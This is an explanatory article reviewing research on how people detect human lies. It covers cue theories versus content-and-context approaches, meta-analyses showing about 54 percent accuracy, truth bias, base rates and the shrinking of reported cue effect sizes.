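# Detecting human lies: behavioural cues, background knowledge and why cue-reading barely beats chance

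## What counts as a cue, and the two approaches to catching lies

Deception detection is deciding whether another person is deliberately misleading someone. Police officers, jurors, border guards and employers all do it, mostly without instruments, and psychologists and communication researchers have studied their accuracy for decades. Some people look and listen for signs in the speaker's behaviour, such as an averted gaze or a strained voice. Others compare what the speaker says with evidence and what they already know about the situation. American courts formally recognise the use of behaviour to judge honesty. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) quotes model instructions that direct jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

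Suppose an employee arrives forty minutes late and says that her train stopped outside the station. Her supervisor thinks she is lying because she looked at the floor, her voice went up, and she kept the story short. According to *I Told You So!*, a study of beliefs about verbal cues, people across the world, including police officers, teachers and social workers, expect liars to avoid eye contact and appear nervous. But an honest employee may look and sound the same if she feels embarrassed or already has two warnings for lateness.

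The supervisor could instead ignore the employee's manner and check her story against other facts about that morning. The railway publishes its delays. A colleague who lives on the same line arrived on time. The supervisor had refused the employee's request for that morning off, which gave the employee a reason to invent an excuse. None of this is conclusive alone (the colleague may have caught an earlier train), but a record of a forty-minute stoppage would support her story however nervous she looked.

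### Cue, demeanour, content and context

Deception is a deliberate attempt to mislead someone. If the employee misread the station clock and believes that a fifteen-minute stop lasted forty minutes, her statement is false but not deceptive. She can deceive without saying anything false, for instance by describing a real ten-minute delay and leaving out that she overslept.

Researchers define "cue" in different ways. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher and prominent critic of cue-based lie detection, reserves the word for specific behaviours that an observer can count, time or otherwise measure (*Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, 2022). These can be nonverbal, such as gaze aversion, finger movements and speech errors, or verbal, such as the number of details in a statement or the type of pronouns. Some other researchers use the term more broadly and count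 even the plausibility of a story as a cue. The narrow definition is practical because two observers with a stopwatch and a transcript should get similar figures.

Cues rarely occur alone. A person who looks away may also fidget and hesitate, and an onlooker combines these cues into one overall impression, such as nervous, friendly or confident, which is called demeanour. Levine compares cues to stars and demeanour to a constellation on the web page *Cues and Cue Theories*. Demeanour can mislead systematically because some people habitually give an impression that does not match what they feel or know. An honest autistic person, for example, may come across as deceptive.

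Content is the meaning of what someone says, as distinct from how they say it or how much they say. Suppose the employee adds that she caught the 7.42, sat in the rear carriage, heard the driver blame a signal fault and changed at Mill Road. The number of details, four, is a cue, and it would be the same if she had named a different train and station. Asking whether the 7.42 ran that day, or whether Mill Road was open, is a judgement of content. A count of checkable details is still a cue on Levine's definition, because the person counting asks only whether someone could check each detail, not whether it is true. Honest people also vary in how much they can report. Levine, for example, has no visual memory and cannot describe a real event in visual detail.

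To test content, a judge needs context, meaning knowledge of the situation, the people and the facts. A supervisor who has never used the line will not notice that the 7.42 does not stop at Mill Road. Levine therefore advises interviewers to investigate before interviewing, so that they can ask better questions and understand the answers. In the non-cue approach, a judge assesses truthfulness from content, context, motive, evidence or admissions instead of cues.

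### The reasoning behind cue theories

Theories that recommend watching for cues differ, and their supporters criticise one another. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, nevertheless groups them as cue theories because they share the same reasoning. They all hold that lying puts a person in a different mental state from telling the truth, that this state produces observable cues, and that an observer who notices the cues can therefore infer the lie, although only with some probability. In the supervisor's office, the employee who invents the stoppage might fear discovery. The fear would tighten the muscles of her vocal folds and raise her pitch, and the supervisor would hear the change.

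Any step in that chain can fail. The employee may feel no fear about such a small excuse, or she may feel it and hide it. She may also be telling the truth and feel just as afraid because her supervisor has accused her. *Unobtrusive Deception Detection*, a chapter on using computers to read cues, concedes all of these points about arousal, the bodily activation that accompanies stress. It adds that people show arousal in opposite ways, with one person swivelling in the chair and another freezing. Cue theories can accommodate these points because their supporters accept that cues are only probable signs, but a cue has to stand out from a lot of unrelated variation before it can help a judge with one particular person.

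Cue theorists disagree mainly about which mental state links lying to behaviour. Ekman and Friesen (1969), in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, emphasised feelings that the liar tries to hide. A nervous job applicant, for example, has to hide the nervousness and act cool and confident, and can fail at either. Ekman and Friesen distinguished leakage, in which behaviour reveals the hidden information, from deception clues, which indicate deception without revealing what is hidden. They expected the legs and feet to reveal more than the face. People learn to control their faces because others watch and respond to them, but hardly anyone comments on feet.

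Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal extended this idea in 1981 with their four-factor theory. The factors are arousal, negative emotion, mental effort and the attempt to control one's own behaviour, which can itself make a liar look wooden. Buller and Burgoon shifted the focus to conversation in their 1996 interpersonal deception theory. They proposed that liars deliberately manage their story and the impression it makes, but also show involuntary signs. Liars also watch the listener for suspicion and adjust their behaviour in response, so cues present early in a conversation may fade later. The cognitive-load account of Vrij and colleagues centres on mental effort. If lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, an interviewer can add a demanding task, and the strain should show more plainly in liars than in truth-tellers.

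Supporters of each theory also state when cues should appear. Ekman requires high stakes, Buller and Burgoon a sufficiently long live exchange, and Vrij some extra prompting from the interviewer. Levine objects that these conditions make the theories hard to disprove, because researchers who find no cue can conclude that the stakes were too low and then cite the missing cue as evidence of low stakes. This objection is fair when researchers devise explanations after seeing their results, but it has less force when they fix the conditions beforehand. Ekman and Friesen specified which situations should be hardest for a liar, giving the example of a murderer testifying to a jury, and an experimenter can vary the stakes before collecting any data.

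### Theories that reject this reasoning

Bella DePaulo, one of the three psychologists behind four-factor theory, later set out a different view, the self-presentation account, in *Nonverbal Behavior and Self Presentation* (DePaulo, 1992). It starts from the observation that honest people manage the impression they make just as liars do. Most everyday lies are small and cause little guilt, so lying and telling the truth should feel much alike. DePaulo still allowed for faint cues, because liars may commit less fully to the impression they are giving and seem too deliberate, so the account differs from cue theories in degree.

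In *Information Manipulation Theory 2*, McCornack, Morrison and colleagues (2014) treat deception as a way of solving conversational problems. A speaker wants a quick, adequate reply and sometimes finds one by leaving out or altering information. The theory holds that lying need not take more effort than telling the truth, because truths and lies come from the same process of speech production. The first formal test of the theory, *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), examined how people manipulate information and did not test the claim about effort.

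Truth-default theory is Levine's own. Levine explains in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people normally assume others are honest, without considering the alternative, until something triggers suspicion. This serves them well because most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves them open to the occasional lie. To catch such lies, Levine recommends attending to content, context and evidence, and trying to persuade the speaker to be honest. Levine is therefore a party to the dispute as well as the person who drew the line between cue theories and the rest, and supporters of Ekman or Vrij might well draw it elsewhere.

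### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on human lie detection comes from variations on a single design, described in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2022). Researchers recruit people, called senders, and arrange for them to lie in some statements and tell the truth in others, so the researchers know which statements are lies. They usually record the statements and play them to other people, called judges, who mark each one as a truth or a lie. The judges have normally never met the senders and have no polygraph (a device that records bodily responses such as blood pressure and breathing) or other aid.

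Accuracy is the share of statements that a judge classifies correctly. Usually half of the statements are lies, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent. The average across the experiments that Bond and DePaulo pooled was 54 percent. The median experiment had about 42 judges and 16 senders, and each judge made 16 judgments.

In a larger experiment, published in 2020, Masip and colleagues had 50 people act as both senders and judges. Each person gave short answers to eight questions on topics such as a favourite holiday destination, a least favourite class or their parents' occupation, and four of the answers, chosen at random, had to be false. Everyone then judged everyone else, making 19,600 judgments in total (50 × 49 × 8). Levine, Daiku and Masip, who later reanalysed the data, report that judges called 63 percent of the answers true, although only 49 percent were (a few senders got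 confused and told an extra lie). This is truth bias, the tendency to judge more statements true than false whatever their actual proportions. Accuracy also varied more between senders than between judges, so the results of an experiment with only two or three senders may reflect those particular people more than lying in general.

Some judges in that experiment were friends of the sender and already knew the true answer. They marked those judgments with an asterisk, and the researchers discarded all 252. This was the right decision for a test of how well people read strangers, but it also removed the cases in which a judge could catch a lie from background knowledge without looking at the sender.

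Judges in the standard experiment also lack other information. They cannot question a recorded sender, look up a fact, wait for a witness or compare the statement with what the sender said last week. The sender's motive doesn't help them, because the experimenter asked for the lie. They also gain little from the base rate, the proportion of statements in a setting that are deceptive, because researchers fix it at about half, and in the 2020 experiment they did not tell the judges this. In many experiments judges hear what the sender says but lack the context to test it. A stranger can do little, for example, with the claim that somebody's favourite holiday was in Portugal.

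Some researchers relax these limits. In about 40 percent of the studies in a 2017 meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues, each judge interviewed one sender and made a single judgment. An interviewer can ask questions but does not necessarily gain independent knowledge of the facts.

### Effect sizes and pooled studies

Researchers usually express the strength of a cue as an effect size, d. This is the difference between the average for lies and the average for truths, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Levine gives the example of a class test with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two students who score 73 and 76 differ by d = 0.3, and a teacher would not feel confident that the second knows more. Honest and deceptive statements differ by about this much in their number of details, which Levine regards as probably the best-documented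 cue. If the counts for truths and for lies both follow bell curves of equal width, and half the statements are lies, even the best possible cut-off at d = 0.3 sorts only about 56 percent of statements correctly. Bond and DePaulo cite benchmarks from social psychology of 0.20 for a small effect, 0.40 for a medium one and 0.60 for a large one.

The correlation r measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a researcher scores each lie as 1 and each truth as 0, and measures the pitch of the speaker's voice in each statement. If average pitch is the same for lies and truths, r is 0. It is 1 only if all the lies have one pitch and all the truths have another, lower pitch. With equal numbers of lies and truths, r = d / √(d² + 4), so a d of 0.95 corresponds to an r of .43, and a d of 0.3 to an r of about .15.

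A meta-analysis statistically pools many studies of one question, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. A pooled effect near zero can mean that a cue has no connection with lying, but it can also arise when liars show more of the behaviour in some studies and less of it in others. Köbis, Bereby-Meyer and colleagues tested part of the cognitive-load account by combining 21 studies, with 792 participants, that timed how quickly people lied and told the truth. Lying took longer, with a very large d of 1.45, which supports the idea that it usually demands more effort. When participants had an extra mental burden, the gap shrank to 1.28 because the burden slowed the truthful answers. This finding counts against the assumption that any added burden will slow liars more than truth-tellers. It does not rule out every way of making liars work harder, since timed responses are very different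 from a police interview.

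## How accurate people are: a meta-analysis of 24,483 judges

The 54 percent average comes from a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo. They looked for every English-language report, published or not, that was available before September 2005 and measured how well people tell lies from truths. They found 206, the oldest from 1941, in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 senders. Earlier reviews had covered at most 39 studies.

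The meta-analysis left out studies in which the judges knew the sender, had received training or advice on what to watch for, or could use an aid such as a polygraph record. It also excluded studies that used only lies or only truths, studies in which senders played an imaginary person, and any results from senders or judges under 17. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds.

### The average and its spread

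Judges in 292 groups marked each statement as a lie or a truth, and the groups averaged 54.0 percent correct. More than three-quarters of the groups scored above 50 percent, but fewer than one in seven scored above 60 percent. The best group scored 73 percent and the worst scored 31 percent.

The extreme scores came from groups that made few judgments, just as ten coin tosses are far more likely than ten thousand to come up 70 percent heads. The group that made the most judgments, 10,304, got 54.3 percent right. Bond and DePaulo estimate that, once sampling error is removed, accuracy varies between studies with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points. Accuracy was 53.2 percent in published studies and 53.8 percent in unpublished ones, so journals did not inflate the average by favouring impressive results.

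Judges correctly classified 61 percent of the truths and 47 percent of the lies. Their accuracy on lies was slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Bond and DePaulo nevertheless call the ability to discriminate "nontrivial", because the effect size looks more impressive than the percentage. To calculate the effect size, d, for each group, they subtracted the share of lies that judges called true from the share of truths that judges called true. They then divided the result by a standard deviation, usually a measure of how much judges differed from one another. On average, judges called 61 percent of truths and 53 percent of lies true, a gap of 8 points. If judges' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, d is 8/20 = 0.40. The average d over all 384 groups, including those that rated honesty on a scale, was 0.39. That is larger than about 60 percent of the effects in a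 compilation of 474 lines of research in social psychology.

This d shows that truths reliably seem a little more honest than lies to judges as a group. It is a poor guide to how often one judge will be right about one statement, because it depends on how widely the judges' scores spread, which depends partly on how many statements each judge hears. Someone who calls truths true 61 percent of the time will typically stray from that figure by about 17 points by chance when judging eight truths, but by only about 9 points when judging 32. A longer session can therefore produce a larger d even if the judges are no more accurate. Bond and DePaulo also calculated d′, which measures the difference in apparent honesty independently of a judge's general readiness to believe people. It was 0.24, which corresponds to at best just under 55 percent accuracy on a single statement.

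### What changes the figure and what does not

The averages for different kinds of experiment fall within a few points of one another.

| Type of experiment | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judges saw the sender without sound | 50.5% |
| Judges heard the sender without a picture | 53.0% |
| Judges saw and heard the sender | 54.0% |
| Sender had no special reason to seek belief | 53.4% |
| Sender had such a reason | 53.9% |
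| Sender had no time to prepare | 53.2% |
| Sender had time to prepare | 53.7% |
| Judges had no relevant professional experience | 53.3% |
| Judges had relevant professional experience | 54.5% |

Sound makes the clearest difference. Judges who watched silent video were hardly better than chance, and they also did worse in experiments that compared the media directly. Judges who read a transcript did better than those who watched silent video, and did not differ significantly from those who heard the sender, with or without video. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, also found no significant difference in accuracy among 246 participants who had a transcript, a sound recording or a video with sound.

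These results are hard to reconcile with the advice to jurors to study a witness's demeanour, at least the visible part. They also support only half of what Ekman and Friesen predicted. Judges who saw only a face could not tell lies from truths, as predicted, but neither could judges who saw only a body. The second result is weak because only nine groups saw a body alone. The value of a transcript does not settle whether judges should attend to content or to cues, because a transcript preserves verbal cues, such as the number of details, as well as meaning.

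Professional experience hardly improves accuracy. The collection included 2,842 people whose work should have taught them something about lying, among them police officers, judges, customs officials, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 20 comparisons where professionals and nonprofessionals judged the same statements, the professionals did no better (d = −0.025). Their lead of about one point in the table shrinks to half a point, which is not statistically significant, after adjusting for other differences between the studies. They were more suspicious, however, and called 52 percent of statements true, compared with 56 percent for nonprofessionals. Everyone in these experiments, including detectives, had only a short statement by a stranger to judge, so the comparison tests whether experience teaches people to read behaviour but not whether it makes them better investigators.

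Familiarity with the sender's manner helped somewhat. In 21 comparisons, judges who had already watched the sender were 55.9 percent accurate, against 52.3 percent for those who had not. Judges also did slightly better when senders had no time to prepare (d = 0.14 in experiments that varied preparation time).

The evidence on motivation, which bears on Ekman's requirement of high stakes, is mixed. In experiments that varied the sender's motivation, judges could tell motivated lies from truths slightly more easily (d = 0.17), but this advantage disappears across the full set of studies. Motivation makes people look less honest whether or not they are lying. Judges of silent video believed 54 percent of unmotivated senders and 47 percent of motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo suggest that a speaker who fears being disbelieved starts to look like the popular image of a tormented liar, which would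 put a frightened honest witness at a disadvantage.

Bond and DePaulo say that accuracy also stays within a few points of 50 percent when the stakes are high. In reply to critics who have long complained that laboratory lies are trivial, they point out that researchers have also studied murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies during criminal interrogations. Few experiments gave the judges a reason to try hard. One at the University of California, San Diego, reported in *Why Don't People Lie More*, rewarded senders for persuading and judges for guessing correctly, and the judges were still not much better than chance.

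### Are some people exceptionally good at it?

Bond and DePaulo found little evidence that the 54 percent average combines a few gifted judges with many poor ones. In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), which covered 247 groups of judges, they separated real differences in ability from differences due to luck. The real differences were minute, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people than in how well they told lies from truths.

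Some judges will score well by luck alone. Suppose every judge has the same 54 percent chance of being right about each of 16 statements. About 7 judges in 100 will get at least 12 right, a score of 75 percent, so a typical experiment with some 40 judges should produce about three apparent experts. The 2008 analysis does not rule out a handful of gifted people among thousands. But a high score on one short test is poor evidence of such a gift, and anyone who claims to have found a gifted judge needs to test that person again with new senders.

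### Truth bias and the proportion of lies

The difference between 61 percent accuracy for truths and 47 percent for lies comes mainly from truth bias. Judges called about 57 percent of statements true, although in most experiments only half were. If they had done so at random, they would have classified 57 percent of the truths and 43 percent of the lies correctly, so their ability to tell truths from lies added only four points to each score. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, calls the higher accuracy for truths the veracity effect. It can be much larger than average, as in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, where 79 percent of observers who judged an honest interviewee were right, against 47 percent of those who judged a deceptive one.

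People are especially likely to believe someone they are talking to. Judges who took part in the conversation called 65 percent of statements true, about ten points more than onlookers, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy in controlled comparisons. Questioning can strengthen this bias through what Levine describes as a "probing effect", in which observers are more likely to believe the same answer if they have heard someone question the speaker. Hearing the questions does not make observers more accurate.

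Because judges do better with truths, their overall accuracy depends on how many truths they encounter. Hee Sun Park and Levine expressed this as a formula in 2001:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy for truths) + (share of lies × accuracy for lies)

When half the statements are true, the formula gives 0.5 × 61 + 0.5 × 47 = 54 percent. When nine in ten are true, it gives 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47, or about 60 percent. When only one in ten is true, accuracy falls to about 48 percent. The judges are equally good at telling lies from truths in all three cases. The 54 percent figure therefore depends partly on the experimenters' usual choice to make half the statements lies, as they did for 343 of the 384 groups in the collection. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same collection, examines the implications of that choice.

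If 900 of 1,000 statements are true, judges with average accuracy would classify about 60 percent correctly, while a person who believed everybody would get 90 percent right. The judges would catch 47 of the 100 lies but would also disbelieve 351 truths, so only about 12 percent of their accusations would be correct.

This arithmetic holds only if judges are equally inclined to believe people in every setting. Bond and DePaulo doubt that they are, because people have some idea of where lies are common and may become warier there. Liars have similar ideas, and sensible ones will lie where people are trusting.

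### When people start to suspect

Experimenters ask their judges whether a statement is a lie, but in ordinary life something else has to prompt that question. According to truth-default theory, the triggers that can make a listener doubt a statement include an apparent motive to lie, an odd manner, a warning from somebody else and knowledge that the statement is false. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a review of deception in autism, explains that under this theory a strong enough trigger makes the listener suspicious, and they begin to scrutinise the message. If their doubts then pass a further threshold, they conclude that it is a lie, and otherwise they go back to believing it.

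*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) notes that psychologists often employ assistants who pose as fellow participants in their experiments. The real participants almost never suspect them, so their accuracy at detecting this deception is close to zero, far below the 54 percent average. *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (Clare, 2014) reports that people in typical deception experiments infrequently judge honesty unless prompted. Standard experiments ask for that judgment, so they probably overstate how many lies people notice as they hear them. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street) compares truth-default theory with a rival explanation of truth bias, the adaptive account, which treats the bias as a reasoned use of the information available.

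In 1990, McCornack and Levine warned judges that they might hear lies, which reduced the judges' truth bias without eliminating it. Kim and Levine later found that suspicious judges caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Whether suspicion improves overall accuracy depends again on the base rate of lies. If suspicion raised accuracy for lies from 47 to 57 percent and lowered accuracy for truths from 61 to 51 percent, overall accuracy would stay at 54 percent when half the statements were lies. It would fall from about 60 to 52 percent when nine in ten statements were true, and rise from about 48 to 56 percent when nine in ten were lies.

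Trusting people also seem more inclined to believe statements, but no more accurate at judging them. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* cites this result from a larger replication of an experiment with eight videos of simulated job interviews. The original experiment had suggested that trusting people are better at spotting lies, perhaps because they expose themselves to more of them.

### A dispute over distrust

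In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) expected distrust to make people deliberate, and deliberation to make them rely on mistaken beliefs about how liars behave. To create distrust without mentioning it, they asked some participants to squint while watching videos. They asked others to open their eyes wide, which was meant to create trust. In a pilot test with 24 people, those who squinted rated faces as less trustworthy.

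In the first experiment, 93 students watched eight clips of people who denied stealing $100, half of them falsely, and rated their deceptiveness from 1 to 7. Students with wide eyes correctly rated liars as more deceptive than truth-tellers, by an average of 4.2 to 3.3. Those who squinted gave truth-tellers 4.2 and liars 3.3. In the second experiment, each of 54 students saw one of four silent clips. The squinting group again rated truth-tellers as more deceptive, by 5.3 to 3.2, while neither the wide-eyed group nor a group without eye instructions distinguished significantly between liars and truth-tellers. Squinting students who had watched a truth-teller also mentioned more of the false signs of lying, such as gaze aversion and smiling.

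Levine accepts that distrust makes people worse at recognising truths but doubts the reversal and the explanation for it. A judge who relies on a useless cue should still be right about 50 percent of the time. To do much worse than chance, a judge needs a cue that points strongly in the wrong direction, and these false signs do not. Levine thinks the senders in the clips are a more likely cause, because some honest people seem dishonest and some liars seem sincere, and a small set of clips can easily include too many of either.

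In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) distinguish distrust from suspicion. A suspicious person is unsure of someone's motives and looks for more information, whereas a distrustful person already expects the worst, so studies of suspicion may not predict the effects of distrust. They add that one of the false signs points the wrong way, since many people think liars move their hands more, when research suggests they move them less. They had also found that false beliefs accounted for only part of the effect, so another mechanism may be involved.

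The point about hand movements is correct, but the effect seems too small to explain the results, since only 28 percent of participants mentioned them and the reversal in the second experiment was about two standard deviations. Levine's explanation that the senders were unusual could account for one group judging badly, but it doesn't fully explain the first experiment, where both groups watched the same eight clips and the wide-eyed group judged them unusually well, with a d of 1.07 against the usual 0.4 or so. Squinting would also have to change which features of those senders the students relied on. With only eight clips in one experiment and four in the other, neither side can separate the effect of distrust from the peculiarities of the people on the screen, but a repeat with several dozen senders could.

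## What liars do differently: a meta-analysis of 158 cues

Judges classify only 54 percent of statements correctly, perhaps because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs. Researchers can separate these explanations by measuring the senders' behaviour directly. They count how often each sender smiles, pauses or shifts position, and compare the lies with the truths.

DePaulo and five colleagues pooled this research in *Cues to deception* (2003), a meta-analysis that critics and defenders of cue-reading still argue over. They collected 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from 120 samples of senders and analysed each cue separately, even where the original study had measured several at once.

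The original researchers counted or timed some cues, such as posture shifts or the delay before an answer (response latency), and used ratings for others, such as how nervous or uncertain a speaker seemed. Levine would class a nervous appearance as demeanour rather than a cue, but DePaulo and colleagues included such impressions alongside the counts. How a behaviour is coded can change the result. Liars fidgeted slightly more than truth-tellers in studies of fidgeting in general (d = 0.16), but not in studies of self-fidgeting, such as touching one's own face or hair (d = −0.01).

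Overall, liars were less forthcoming than truth-tellers, told less compelling stories, seemed tenser and made a worse impression. Their stories also contained fewer ordinary imperfections, such as the speaker correcting a detail or admitting to having forgotten one. This contradicts the popular idea that honest people tell a story smoothly and liars stumble. But most differences were small, with a median d of 0.10, and many behaviours had no discernible link with lying.

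In their 2019 review of these results, Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag focused on the 50 cues examined in at least six studies. Only 14 of the 50 differed significantly between lies and truths. The largest difference, 0.55, was in verbal and vocal immediacy, meaning how direct and involved the speaker sounds. Of the 35 cues that were at least partly nonverbal, 25 showed no relationship with lying.

The table lists six well-studied cues. A positive d means the cue was more common or more pronounced in lies, and a negative d means the opposite. The last column gives the accuracy a judge could reach using that cue alone under ideal conditions.

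| Cue | Effect size d | Studies | Best accuracy from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye contact | 0.01 | 32 | 50.2% |
| Smiling | 0.00 | 27 | 50.0% |
| Response latency | 0.02 | 32 | 50.4% |
| Vocal pitch | 0.21 | 12 | 54.2% |
| Nervous appearance | 0.27 | 16 | 55.4% |
| Number of details | −0.30 | 24 | 56.0% |

Eye contact, which people across the world expect liars to avoid, was practically the same in lies and truths. Among the 26 cues with at least ten studies each, eight differed significantly between lies and truths, and the largest effect among those eight was 0.30, for details. (Levine lists 21 studies of pitch instead of 12, probably because the digits were transposed.)

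### Converting an effect size into accuracy

Suppose a judge measures one cue perfectly and calls every statement that scores above a cut-off a lie. Truths average 0 on this cue and lies average d, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width, and half the statements are lies, the best cut-off is d/2, halfway between the averages.

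A truth then falls below the cut-off with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. The two curves are mirror images around the cut-off, so a lie falls above it with the same probability. The share of all statements that the judge classifies correctly is therefore:

best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

For a cue that is rarer in lies, such as details, the judge reverses the rule and uses the absolute value of d. This formula gives the last column of the table. A judge who measured pitch perfectly and ignored everything else would do about as well as the average person in Bond and DePaulo's collection. To reach 75 percent, a single cue would need a d of about 1.35, more than four times the effect for details.

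These figures overstate how well a real judge would do, because a real judge would measure the cue imperfectly and would not know the best cut-off. They could instead be too low if the curves had an unusual shape. For example, if one liar in twenty turned bright red and no honest person ever did, a judge could trust that sign completely, although it would seldom appear. DePaulo and colleagues found no cue of this kind.

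The assumption that half the statements are lies matters even more. If only one statement in ten is a lie and d is 0.30, a statement has to score about 7.5 standard deviations beyond the honest average on the cue before it is more likely to be a lie than a truth. Almost nothing in ordinary speech is that extreme, so a judge with only this cue would make the fewest mistakes by believing everybody.

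### When cues are stronger

DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues when senders had a reason to succeed. The effect was larger when success reflected on them as people, as when an experimenter described skilful lying as a mark of talent, than when they stood to gain money. Cues were also stronger when senders lied about something they had done wrong.

Frank and Svetieva drew attention to the size of this difference in 2012. In studies with highly motivated senders, the effect was 0.59 for pitch and 0.35 for nervousness or tension. In studies with less motivated senders, neither effect differed significantly from zero. By the same conversion, pitch could give about 62 percent accuracy with motivated senders, and nervousness about 57 percent.

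Ekman's claim that liars reveal more when the stakes are high therefore has some support, but the comparison is rough. Dividing a dozen pitch studies into two groups leaves only a few in each, and the groups may differ in other ways, such as the topic of the lie. A student who wants to seem talented also has much less at stake than a murder suspect, and Frank and Svetieva call motivation an imperfect approximation to stakes.

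### Shrinking estimates

Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt later published two smaller meta-analyses with stricter rules for including studies. *Paraverbal indicators of deception* (2006) covered nine features of speech, such as pitch and timing. When all studies counted equally, four features were reliably related to lying. Liars had higher voices, took longer to respond, made more speech errors and gave shorter messages. When Sporer and Schwandt gave larger studies more weight, only pitch and response time remained reliable, which suggests that much of the evidence for the other two came from smaller studies. Their 2007 meta-analysis covered body movements and facial behaviour.

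Levine compares both of these and the 2003 meta-analysis with a 1981 meta-analysis by Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal. At that time, researchers had studied each cue between two and 16 times. The table below shows the size of some of the effects, but not their direction.

| Cue | 1981 | 2003 | 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal pitch | 2.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Pupil dilation | 1.49 | 0.39 | not reported |
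| Blinking | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Eye contact | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Response latency | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Hand movements | not reported | 0.00 | 0.38 |

If the 1981 estimate for pitch had held up, a judge with a pitch meter could have classified about 87 percent of statements correctly. The 2003 estimate reduces that to 54 percent. For pupil dilation, the figure falls from about 77 to 58 percent.

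The effects for response latency and hand movements seem larger after 2003, but the later figures come from less evidence. For hand movements, the 2007 effect of 0.38 comes from five studies with 308 people, while the earlier effect of 0.00 comes from 29 studies with 951 people. The idea that liars move their hands less, which came up in the dispute over distrust, is therefore less well supported than the 2007 figure suggests. Levine thinks the stricter selection of studies may explain the difference.

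Single experiments can mislead as much as early averages. In a 1985 experiment that Levine considers unusually realistic, deTurck and Miller compared liars with two groups of truth-tellers, one ordinary and one aroused for a reason other than lying. Six behaviours, including hand gestures, pauses and response latency, separated the liars from both groups, with effects from 0.72 to 1.18. In the 2003 meta-analysis, the effects for hand movements, silent pauses and response latency were all 0.02 or less.

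Levine also finds the pattern within the 2003 data, where cues with more studies tend to have smaller effects, and calls it a decline effect. Chance alone would produce some of it. If a cue had no connection with lying, three experiments with 40 people each, half of them lying, would still typically give an average effect of about 0.15 in one direction or the other, and thirty such experiments would give about 0.05. Rarely studied cues will therefore look stronger even if researchers publish everything they find. But when a real effect exists, chance is as likely to shrink it as to inflate it, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall in the effect for pitch from 2.26 to 0.21.

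The decline does not apply to every cue, as the estimated effect for total details has grown. *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 meta-analysis by Amado and colleagues that put the effect at 0.55, nearly twice the 2003 figure. That corresponds to about 61 percent accuracy from detail alone.

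### How small studies exaggerate cues

In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Timothy Luke, a psychologist who studies deception, investigated whether the research process itself could produce large effects. He examined existing cue studies and ran Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer generates many imaginary experiments from a true effect that the researcher has chosen. The researcher can then discard some results, as journals might, and measure how far the average of the rest is from the true effect. Luke showed that selective publication, small samples and few studies per cue can greatly inflate a cue's apparent strength.

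Suppose the true effect of a cue is 0.10, and many researchers each compare 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if the observed effect is at least 0.64 in either direction. About six experiments in a hundred will reach that size by chance. If journals print only those six, every published effect will be more than six times the true size, and roughly one in five will point in the wrong direction. Larger samples reduce the problem because a smaller observed effect is then significant.

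Researchers who measure many behaviours are more likely to find one that appears significant by chance. If ten behaviours are unrelated to lying and independent of one another, the chance that at least one appears significant is about 40 percent. The researchers may then emphasise that one and say little about the other nine. Studies of judges' accuracy leave less room for this because they usually have one main result, and Bond and DePaulo found almost the same accuracy in published and unpublished studies.

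Luke concluded that the existing estimates are too imprecise to establish whether a given cue is real. The same imprecision makes it harder to rule cues out. Even the estimate of 0.00 for hand movements has a margin of error of roughly 0.13 in either direction, assuming that each of the 951 people either only lied or only told the truth and that the studies measured the same underlying effect. A true effect of 0.13 would raise accuracy to about 53 percent. The evidence is therefore consistent with a weak general tendency, but not with one that would help a judge much.

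Specialists still disagree about what the research has established. Luke and colleagues surveyed them for *What have we learned about cues to deception* (2025). BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* reports that the experts were split on whether liars show some behaviours more often than truth-tellers, less often or equally often. The survey measured opinion rather than behaviour, but experts could hardly disagree about the direction of a large, consistent effect.

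### Do averages hide valid cues?

Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators of Deception and Associated Mental States*, accept the figures in the 2003 meta-analysis but think other researchers have read too much into them. Both declare that they work for Humintell, a company that does research and training on behavioural signs of deception. They therefore have a commercial interest in the answer, but their objection still deserves to be tested on its merits.

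Matsumoto and Wilson point out that most of the studies involved trivial lies with no reward or punishment. In some, the senders were alone and had only to hide their feelings or pain. Few if any asked someone to lie about a crime or a malicious plan to an interviewer who would judge them, with consequences for failing. Averaging these studies could obscure cues that appear only in a police interview or at a checkpoint. Matsumoto and Wilson would therefore limit the conclusion to single behaviours in low-stakes lies or in people hiding their feelings while alone.

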